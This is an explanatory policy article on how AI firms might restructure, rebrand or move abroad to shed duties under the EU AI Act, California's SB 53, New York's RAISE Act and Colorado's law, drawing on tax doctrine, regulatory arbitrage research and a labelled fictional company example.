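# Preventing firms from restructuring to escape role-based AI safety obligations

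## Who owes what under role-based AI laws

Role-based AI laws set a firm's safety duties according to whether it develops, supplies or uses an AI system. A system's developer has more duties than a hospital or shop that uses it, and a company that trains one of the largest models has more still. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works this way, as do newer statutes in California, New York and Colorado. Because duties depend on role, a firm can sometimes reduce them by moving work into a subsidiary, rewriting a contract or letting another company put its name on a product, even though the technology and its dangers stay the same. Tax authorities have dealt with similar manoeuvres since the 1930s, and much of what they learned is relevant to how legislators should draft AI duties.

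### Why the duties follow the role

Several companies are usually involved in making and using an AI product. For example, one company trains a general model, another adapts it to rank job applicants, and an employer buys the ranking tool and acts on its scores. If the tool marks down older applicants, the fault may lie with the original training data, the adaptation, or an employer who treats a rough score as final.

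The main reason to put duties on developers is that only they can repair the model. They hold the training data, the test results and the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), and one correction reaches every customer. The main reason to put duties on users is that only they know what the model is used for. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) gives the example of a facial recognition system that can help find missing children or carry out mass surveillance, and whose developer may not know which it is being used for.

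Legislators divide duties among firms by role because imposing every duty on every firm would waste effort. A hospital cannot document a training run it never saw, for example, and a model developer has no contact with the patients who need warnings. Legislators also require the firms to exchange information. In the EU, the developer must give instructions to the firm using the system, which must report problems back to the developer.

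Role-based laws use a firm's role as a stand-in for what it controls and knows, but these don't always match. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, while one that publishes the weights for anyone to download can do neither, though the law may give both the same role. The EU's legislators faced this problem when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The recitals (explanatory notes) to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tie some of the corrective steps that a developer owes under a new ban on sexual imagery made without consent to the way it releases its system. A firm that restructures to shed duties exploits such mismatches between its role and what it controls and knows.

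### The European Union's AI Act

The central role in the AI Act is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market (or puts a system into service) under its own name or trademark, for payment or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An importer is a firm in the Union that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside the Union. A distributor is any other firm in the supply chain that makes a system available in the Union. A firm can hold more than one role, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it is both provider and deployer.

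The heaviest duties on systems apply to those that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain listed uses, among them recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must

- manage its risks and the quality of its data;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
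- design it for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before sale;
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

Importers must verify that the provider has met its obligations, and distributors must check that the required documents come with the system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep the logs they control and report problems to the provider. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and firms that assess credit or price insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Providers have far more obligations, which Fabiano finds in more than 80 of the Act's 113 articles. Under Article 25, a deployer or distributor can become a provider if it rebrands or substantially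 modifies a high-risk system.

The provider of a general-purpose model has separate duties. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The provider must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses what the Act terms systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model (including by testing it with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A firm that only uses the finished product has none of these duties.

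Other rules in the Act, such as the ban on AI-made sexual imagery of real people without their consent, give providers and deployers different duties for the same danger. A provider breaks this ban by marketing a system meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make them. A firm that changes from provider to deployer therefore no longer has the duty to build safeguards, only the duty not to misuse the system.

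Transparency duties also depend on a firm's role. System providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The marking rule does not bind model providers directly. *The EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls this an odd quirk. In practice, system providers press their model suppliers for marking tools, and many model companies sell systems of their own.

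The Act also covers non-EU providers that sell into the EU, as well as non-EU providers and deployers when people in the EU use their system's output. According to Slaughter and May, the output rule exists at least partly to stop firms from sending EU data abroad for processing and bringing back only the result. The rule is broad enough that a single AI-made picture shared on European social media could in principle bring a non-EU provider within scope.

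### Training compute as a threshold

Several AI laws identify the most powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

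The number of operations used in training is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds of training. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations per second would perform 10^19 per second. They would reach 10^25 in a million seconds, or about twelve days, and 10^26 in nearly four months.

Legislators like to use training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. But the European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, and the threshold can cover too few models or too many. Slaughter and May point to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" so that the student picks up many of the teacher's abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines,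 the teacher's compute does not count towards the student's total, so a capable student can fall well below the threshold. A growing number of models may also pass the threshold and overwhelm the regulator.

The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. It cannot do that for a specialised model, such as one built for biological research, however dangerous the model is. California's definition has no such override. Its legislators knew of this limit. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

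### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines only two roles, and neither covers a firm that only uses AI. A frontier developer is a person that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a parent with it), had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

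The statute targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a listed event, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

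According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

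Large frontier developers have all these duties and must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they measure dangerous capabilities, what they do in response, how they secure unreleased weights and how they handle risks from using a model internally. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' involvement. The developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

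Revenue is measured each year, so a firm can drop out of the large-developer category after a poor year or a sale. But a firm that has trained a frontier model cannot undo having done so. A firm can reliably avoid being either kind of developer only if another legal person does the training or every run stays under the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original identified large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test, so revenue now determines the tier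 of any firm that meets the compute threshold. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has the power to make rules.

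The word "deploy" causes confusion because its meaning differs across these laws. In New York's and California's statutes, deploying a model means making it available to others, whereas in the EU a deployer is the firm that receives it.

### Colorado

In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repealed the state's broad 2024 AI act and replaced it with a narrower one. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, regardless of the size of the model.

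A developer is a business that makes or sells covered technology, makes a component intended for it, or deliberately modifies another system so that it becomes covered. It must give each deployer a description of the intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also notify deployers of material updates. A deployer is a business that uses the technology, and it must tell people beforehand that it does. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years.

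A company that builds a tool for internal use, including by its affiliates, and does not offer it to anyone else for such decisions is not a developer, though it still owes a deployer's duties if it uses the tool on job applicants. A developer also loses that status when an unaffiliated person modifies its system in a way that changes the intended use. Because that person must be unaffiliated, a company cannot escape the role by having a sister company make the change.

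### What a change of role removes

The table shows what a firm sheds under the EU and California laws when it moves to a lighter role.

| Change of role | Duties the firm sheds | Duties it still owes | When the shed duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of a high-risk system to deployer | Risk and data management, technical documentation, quality management, conformity assessment, monitoring after sale | Follow instructions, oversee use, keep logs, report problems | From 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
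| EU: provider of a system that generates content to deployer | Telling people that they face an AI, machine-readable marking | Disclose deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to deployer of a system built on it | Model documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, evaluation, reduction of systemic risk, incident reports, model security | None for the model itself | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
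| California: large frontier developer to frontier developer | Frontier AI framework, published risk assessments, summaries on internal use, anonymous reporting channel | Basic transparency report, incident reports, honest statements, no retaliation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California: frontier developer to neither | Everything that remained | None under SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 |

If a firm in the EU becomes a mere deployer of a system on the market, some other firm should be the system's provider. The duties then pass to that firm, but this only works if it has the staff, money and access to perform them. By contrast, when a Californian developer falls below $500 million in annual revenue, its framework duty lapses and no other firm takes it on.

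### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the July amendments did not postpone them. The transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Bans on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material also took effect on 2 December. The Act's older prohibitions have applied since February 2025, as has a duty on providers and deployers to see that their staff understand AI. The amendments softened this duty, which now requires them only to take measures that support that understanding.

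Legislators postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A transitional rule gives providers a reason to launch early. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a type on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

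SB 53's duties on developers have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's amended act and Colorado's new one both start on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay Colorado's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For now, then, companies that train large models have the strongest reasons to change role. Makers of recruitment or credit tools have a year or more to restructure before the EU's heaviest duties apply to them.

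### Avoidance, evasion and regulatory arbitrage

Suppose a town requires a second fire exit in any restaurant with more than 50 seats. An owner with 60 seats could escape the rule by removing fifteen, but that would also leave fewer people in the room if a fire started, which is the outcome the town wanted.

The owner could instead keep all 60 seats and tell the inspector that there are 45. This is evasion, because it breaks the law. Or the owner could set up two companies, lease half the room to each, and run two 30-seat restaurants with one kitchen and one door. Neither restaurant would break the rule, but the diners would be in as much danger as before. This is avoidance, which means lowering one's duties while obeying the letter of the law. If the town asks less of private clubs, the owner might also register the place as a club and sell memberships at the door for a token price. This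 is regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a legal form because the law treats it more lightly than another form with the same practical effect. It is one of the most common ways to avoid a duty.

Fabiano's example of arbitrage under the AI Act is a firm that outsources the technical work on a system but keeps commercial control and the market benefits. That firm is still the provider under the Act if it markets the system under its own name, no matter who wrote the code. The provider definition is less effective when the firm that built the system and still runs it lets it be marketed under someone else's name.

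Most firms that change roles do so for ordinary business reasons. A start-up may stop training its own models because licensing one is cheaper. A company may sell a product line to a buyer who takes over the engineers, the weights and the customers. In both cases the firm can no longer do what its old duties require. A law that treated every such change as suspect would keep those duties in place and punish firms for specialising.

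The problem is the smaller set of changes that leave the risk and the control where they were. If a company moves its model into a new subsidiary, but the same engineers go on training it and the same executives decide when to release it, the move changes only which company legally holds the model. This can happen without bad faith. A developer might let a retailer sell its system under the retailer's brand simply to reach more customers, while it goes on hosting the model, updating it and receiving every complaint. The developer is still the firm that can fix the model, so a legislator who cares about safety has reason to keep the developer's duties on it.

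## Finding the points where restructuring lightens a firm's duties

Legislators can look for such weak points while a law is still a draft. They can list every fact that triggers a duty and ask how a firm could change each fact while selling the same product and keeping the same control over it. They can then compare what the firm would save with what the change would cost.

One duty often depends on several facts. California's duty to publish a frontier AI framework, for instance, depends on who trained the model, whether it is general-purpose, how much compute the training took and how much the company and its affiliates earned the year before. Changing any one of these can be enough to escape the duty, so a drafter has to list them all and test each separately.

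The test holds the product and the control constant, so it excludes changes that reduce the danger, such as training a weaker model to stay under a compute threshold. The table applies the test to some of the EU and California triggers.

| Fact that triggers duties | How a firm could change it | What stays the same | Main cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: the name on the product | Let a customer sell it under the customer's brand | Who hosts, updates and repairs it | Weaker brand, dependence on the seller |
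| EU: the purpose stated in the provider's documents | Rewrite the instructions and advertising | The model and most of its uses | Some lost sales |
| EU: a substantial modification | Rewrite the model's prompts and leave its weights alone | Much of the change in behaviour | Sometimes poorer results |
| EU: use of the output in the Union | Have staff abroad read the output and send on only a decision | The AI's influence on the decision | Wages and delay |
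| California: a training run above 10^26 FLOP | Divide the training between two companies | Total compute and the finished model | Contracts and separate accounts |
| California: revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Sell enough of the training company that it no longer counts as an affiliate | The former owner's practical say over releases | A share of the profits for outside investors |

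### A taxonomy of ways to avoid the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, did a similar exercise for the whole AI Act. They included a move only if it obeyed the letter of the Act, worked against its intent and made economic sense for the firm. On the last point, they cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm facing these costs and fines has good reason to look for a legal way to avoid the duties.

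Restructuring moves differ in how much of the EU AI Act they let a firm escape. Some take a product outside the Act's scope altogether. For example, a firm might have a person sign off on everything an AI system recommends, then argue that the combination no longer fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some autonomy. The risk may be no lower, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice and pass on its mistakes. Seed producers made a similar move when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They altered seeds with radiation and chemicals to get comparable crops that the legal definition didn't cover.

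A firm could also use the Act's exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. It could label commercial work as research, or release a model under an open licence while withholding what others need to use it. Japan set a precedent for the first move by killing about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. The open-source exemption is little help to the firms with the heaviest duties, since it does not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk.

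In the last group, the firm remains subject to the Act but moves into a category with lighter duties. It can present its product as a different type of AI, keep it in a lower risk class (for example, by distilling a small model from a large one), or take on a different role.

The taxonomy lists possible moves. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms actually avoiding the Act, which was new when they wrote, so they often argued from precedents in other fields. No court had interpreted the Act either, and they accept that some of these moves might prove implausible once courts do. They add that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. A drafter can use the taxonomy to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often firms make these moves.

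### Moves that change a firm's role

A lab can put its training in one company and its sales in another. The effect depends on which activity triggers the duties. In the EU, the trigger is mainly release. Under the amended text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The sales company is the provider if it markets the model as its own, even if it employs no engineers. In California, the trigger is training, so a company that only sells the model is not its developer, however much it earns. A Californian lab therefore has a reason to keep its training company small and, on paper, unaffiliated.

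Licensing and rebranding put a customer's name on the developer's product. Slaughter and May note that, for high-risk systems, the two parties can also decide by contract which of them has the provider's responsibilities. A developer with more bargaining power could therefore push those duties onto a smaller customer. Yew and colleagues compare this with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which the firm that controls the use of personal data has more duties than a firm that processes the data on its behalf. Microsoft, for instance, argued that schools were the controllers of their students' data and so had to inform the students.

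A firm can even move into a category with lighter duties by buying another business. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes how Pandora, an internet radio service, bought a broadcast radio station to reclassify itself and pay less in music royalties. The statute did not prohibit this, though its drafters had not expected it.

Narrowing a system's stated purpose is probably the easiest move. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the provider controls a fact that triggers its own duties. If it lists only a few uses, it has fewer risks to test for. A customer who then uses the system for an unlisted high-risk purpose can become the provider instead. Yew and colleagues conclude that providers have an incentive to anticipate few of the ways customers will use their systems.

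The opposite move can work too. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so a company with a tutoring system could describe it as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. Students would get the same tool, but the company would have fewer duties.

Deployers have a reason to keep their modifications small, since a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes a provider. A deployer that wants a system to behave differently could fine-tune the underlying model, which changes its weights by training it on new examples, or write detailed instructions for the model to read with each request, which leaves the weights unchanged. Yew and colleagues point out that even when the effect is the same, the second method gives the deployer room to argue that it made no substantial modification.

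### Moving abroad

A firm can also keep its role and move the activity to another country. Suppose a Dutch bank sends its loan applications to a company in Singapore, which scores them with an AI system on its own servers and returns the scores. Nobody has sold the system in the EU or run it there, yet its scores affect who in the Netherlands gets a loan.

Article 2(1)(c) of the Act addresses this by covering the Singapore company if the output of its system "is used in the Union". The European Commission's text of *Recital 22* gives an outsourcing arrangement much like the bank's as an example.

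This deals with the simplest version of the move. To stay outside the Act, the Singapore company would have to break the link between the AI's output and the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest two ways it might try. An employee could read each score and send back only a decision to lend or refuse, so the company could argue that what reached the EU was a human decision. Or the company could use ordinary software to merge several AI outputs into one result before sending anything to the EU.

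The recital's stated aim, to prevent circumvention of the Act, counts against both arguments. So do the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Slaughter and May report that under these guidelines, "split architectures" are assessed as a whole, to stop firms from designing systems to avoid the high-risk rules. An American case also suggests that courts may be unsympathetic to such arguments. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the claim, and focused on Illinois residents having taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

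But the wording leaves other gaps. Article 2(1)(c) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, and a foreign model developer falls under the Act only if it puts its model on the Union market. A developer that sells only to companies outside the EU could therefore stay outside the Act even if those companies' systems serve Europeans. The Act would cover those companies, but they may know little about how the developer trained the model. Yew and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the Union, so training abroad may also lighten the duty to have a copyright policy.

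In other respects the provision may reach too far. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, but the article does not include this condition. The Commission accepts in its transparency guidelines that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself trigger the duties. But Slaughter and May say it's unclear what a provider must do to rely on this, since a restriction in its terms of use may not be enough. A drafter who copies the clause should decide whether the duties depend on intention and put the answer in the article itself.

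### Why firms use some loopholes and ignore others

Changing role must be harder than these examples suggest, or firms would do it all the time. Tax scholars have studied why they don't. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* traces the practice to a gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment, according to the abstract on TaxProf Blog (2010).

According to Pollman, Fleischer argues that planning of this kind is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. His example is a company that could keep its managers in check at the lowest cost by incorporating in Delaware, but accepts a worse structure by incorporating in Bermuda to save tax.

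Fleischer lists five constraints on such planning: legal rules against it, transaction costs, the lawyers' professional reputation, ethics, and politics. He gives little weight to professional reputation and ethics, since arbitrage is common among well-advised firms. Politics constrains a company because it needs goodwill to get government approval or favourable treatment for its deals. A large AI developer that wants public contracts could lose that goodwill through such planning.

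Pollman adds a constraint she calls social licence, the public's acceptance of a business. Uber kept its costs down by classing its drivers as non-employees, and it used a software tool to hide from officials investigating it. After a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused in 2017 to renew Uber's licence, and Uber regained a shorter one in 2018 only after it accepted closer oversight. This constraint depends on people seeing what the company is doing, and while Londoners could see Uber's cars, few people would notice that a different company now held a model's weights.

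She also observes that a firm that moves to another country for one lenient law has to accept the country's other laws too, and may lose staff and investors. Arbitrage is easier when a firm can pick out a single law. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Changing the terms cost far less than moving the company.

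Schizer (2001), in *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning*, showed how much these costs matter by comparing two American tax rules. Section 1259 targets investors who lock in the gain on an asset without selling it. Section 1260 targets those who use derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) to get the returns of an investment without owning it. The two rules use the same statutory language, and in theory investors can avoid either by accepting a modest change in their economic return. Investors commonly did this under section 1259, but they rarely did under section 1260 because securities dealers could not supply the derivative they needed.

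Schizer calls such obstacles frictions, meaning constraints on tax planning that come from outside tax law, such as transaction costs and financial accounting. If a friction already blocks a move, the law does not have to. Without friction, a narrow reform is unlikely to achieve much, because taxpayers adjust the deal just enough to avoid it.

For AI, a drafter should ask whose cooperation a restructuring requires. A firm that divides a training run between two companies may need outside investors for one of them, engineers willing to work there, and a secure way to transfer the weights. These obstacles can shrink. If contract training became a routine service, dividing a run would get easier, and a statute that relied on the difficulty would stop working.

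Frictions can also divert avoidance without stopping it. Gentry and Schizer's *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging* examines 61 public offerings of a type of security that investors can use to hedge shares for tax reasons. The offerings raised $24 billion between 1993 and 2001. Non-tax costs made this method expensive, which helps explain why taxpayers often preferred private deals with derivatives dealers. If a statute made public restructurings costly, AI firms might likewise turn to private contracts, which regulators would find harder to see.

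The market will not close a regulatory gap on its own either, so legislators should expect any loophole they leave to stay open. In financial arbitrage, traders buy where an asset is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage does not make prices converge, because the difference in regulatory cost persists and keeps the prices of equivalent transactions apart.

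Murray (2026) warns in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* that using the term "regulatory arbitrage" for every kind of legal avoidance encourages the belief that all regulation is futile. Schizer's comparison of two similar loopholes is a good reason to reject that belief, since most investors did not use one of them.

### French firms at 49 employees

French employment law provides good evidence that firms respond to legal thresholds. Many duties in France begin when a firm has 50 employees. These include setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee, sharing profits with staff and sending the authorities monthly details of employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure the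 effects of these duties. Its main estimates are for manufacturing in 2000.

In most countries, the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β), where β is a constant. This makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. France has unusually many firms with 49 employees and unusually few with 50 to about 58. Above that size, the line continues at the same slope but lower down.

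The size of the drop reveals what the duties cost. In the model, the duties multiply the number of firms at each size beyond the gap by

T = τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ)),

where τ is 1 plus the cost of the duties as a share of wages, and θ measures how quickly the returns from adding workers diminish. Taking θ as 0.8, Garicano and colleagues estimated that β is about 1.8 and τ is 1.023, so the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour. With these figures T is about 0.91, which means roughly 9% fewer firms at each size than the line from below would predict.

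Crossing the threshold cost firms little. Garicano and colleagues estimate that a firm that hired its fiftieth worker took on duties costing about a fifth of one worker's wage. Yet 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly 49 for two years running, while 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52 stayed the same size. Some firms may have lied about their numbers, but the researchers doubt that this explains much. France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms just below the threshold also had their staff work longer hours and invested more per worker, which suggests that they really were holding back from hiring.

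Much of this is not the kind of avoidance that worries AI legislators. A firm that stays at 49 employees really is smaller, like the restaurant that removes its extra seats. A firm that splits into two companies of 25 under one owner is closer to what worries them. This could work because the law mostly counted employees in each company separately, though each company had to file its own accounts and show that it operated autonomously.

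To check for splitting, Garicano and colleagues first separated stand-alone firms from subsidiaries. They found the break at 50 in both, so splitting cannot explain all of it. When they combined subsidiaries into groups, the break was less pronounced, which could mean that some groups had split. They also found no surge of new companies just below the threshold.

The study is therefore strong evidence that firms notice a threshold even when crossing it costs little, and weaker evidence that they restructure to stay under it. Researchers can't repeat it on frontier AI developers, because too few companies train models with 10^26 FLOP for a graph of them to show a pattern.

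### The example group

The following company group is fictional, and so are all its figures.

- Parent is an AI company with annual revenue of $620 million. It once trained and sold a model made with 1.05×10^26 FLOP.
- TrainCo has revenue of $30 million. Parent owns 45% of it, appoints most of its board and holds an option to buy it back after 18 months. Outside investors have put $200 million into it.
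- TuneCo belongs wholly to Parent.

TrainCo trains a base model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP. TuneCo trains it further with another 0.25×10^26, and Parent sells the result under its own name.

The total is still 1.05×10^26, but neither company's share reaches California's threshold of 10^26, and the company that does most of the training has little revenue. Parent's earlier model still makes it a frontier developer, because California's definition covers past training. Its lawyers would argue that the new product isn't a frontier model, so the duties that come with each frontier model don't apply to it. Whether they would win depends on how the statute counts compute and treats affiliates. Parent still chooses most of TrainCo's directors and decides what to sell.

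The same arrangement does little to lighten duties in the EU, because training TrainCo's base model alone took eight times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and Parent markets the finished model under its own name.

Suppose that the duties would cost the group $6 million a year. Setting up the new structure costs $4 million once. Keeping it going costs another $2 million a year in separate accounts, contracts between the companies and duplicated staff, which are frictions in Schizer's sense. The gain over three years is

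3 × ($6 million − $2 million) − $4 million = $8 million.

The set-up cost cancels the first year's gain, and each later year adds $4 million. If Parent buys TrainCo back after 18 months and the duties return, Parent still gains $2 million. The friction would have to rise from $2 million to about $4.7 million a year to eliminate the three-year gain.

Restructuring on this scale saves money only when the duties are expensive. A firm whose duties cost €400,000, the highest estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, would lose money by restructuring and might rewrite its product description instead.

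The calculation leaves out the chance of a fine and the $200 million from outside investors, which is far larger than the $8 million gain. Parent could say, perhaps truthfully, that it set up TrainCo to raise money and that the lighter duties were incidental.

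## Defining each role by what a firm does

Parent's lawyers could correctly point out that TrainCo and TuneCo, not Parent, trained the new model. Whether this helps Parent depends on how the law defines a developer. If a developer is the company whose staff ran the training, Parent is not the developer. If it is the company that chose what to train and whether to sell it, Parent is the developer, and moving work between its companies does not change that.

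Tax courts have faced a similar choice. Under the doctrine of substance over form, a court judges a transaction by what it does, regardless of what the documents call it. Judges sometimes decline to apply the doctrine, and drafters can study those cases to learn which statutory wording will prevent avoidance through clever structuring.

### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had handed her the shares, they would have been taxed as a dividend, and she would have owed much more tax than on a capital gain.

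The Revenue Act of 1928 seemed to offer a cheaper way. A shareholder owed no tax on receiving stock under "a plan of reorganization". The Act's definition of a reorganization included any transfer of assets from one corporation to another, as long as the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets out what she did:

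1. On 18 September 1928 she set up a new company, the Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own stock to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which passed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33.

She then reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price minus a share of the original cost. The tax commissioner instead taxed her as if United had paid her the whole sale price as a dividend.

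Gregory lost even though she had met every element of the definition. The justices accepted that a taxpayer may lawfully reduce her taxes or avoid them altogether, and that a real reorganization would have counted whatever her reasons. But they read the statute as referring to the reorganization of a corporation's business, and Averill had no business. They agreed that it was a valid corporation, but it did nothing except transfer the shares to Gregory, and it was dissolved immediately afterward.

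The Court could reach this result because "reorganization" names something companies actually do, so the justices could compare the word with the events. "Train" also names something companies do. If TrainCo had no engineers or computers, Parent's staff did all the work, and Parent dissolved TrainCo when the run ended, a court following the reasoning in *Gregory* could find that Parent had trained the model. The TrainCo in the example is a harder case because it does train a model and has $200 million of other people's money.

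### When courts respect the form

In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement that looked artificial. Worthen, an Arkansas bank, wanted a new headquarters. State law capped the interest it could pay on bonds, and Federal Reserve staff would not recommend approving its plan to put so much money into its own premises. So the bank sold the building during construction to the Frank Lyon Company, a home furnishings distributor, and leased it back. Lyon put in $500,000 and borrowed $7.14 million from the insurer New York Life. The bank's rent would equal Lyon's mortgage payments for 25 years. The bank could buy the building back by taking over the unpaid mortgage and returning Lyon's $500,000 with 6% interest.

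The government argued that Lyon had merely lent the bank $500,000 and passed the bank's payments on to New York Life, so Lyon could not claim an owner's tax deductions. Seven of the nine justices disagreed. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the most important fact was that Lyon alone owed the mortgage. If the bank failed, Lyon would have to pay, and the debt on its balance sheet made it harder to borrow more. Lyon was also independent of the bank and had won the deal against other investors, although its chairman sat on the bank's board. Federal regulators had insisted that an independent party own the building. The government lost little or no tax, since the bank could have claimed the same depreciation if it had kept the building.

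Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the number of parties and their reasons largely irrelevant. He looked at who would gain if the building rose in value. The bank would gain, because it could buy the building at a fixed price, while Lyon would get back only its $500,000 with interest, as a lender would. A rival bidder, Goldman Sachs, had proposed that the bank pay at least the building's market value, as one would expect a real owner to propose.

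The majority and Stevens agreed on the facts but disagreed about which ones mattered. An AI law that leaves judges to decide which company is the real developer invites the same disagreement. One judge might look at which company is liable for the training run, and another at which company profits from the model.

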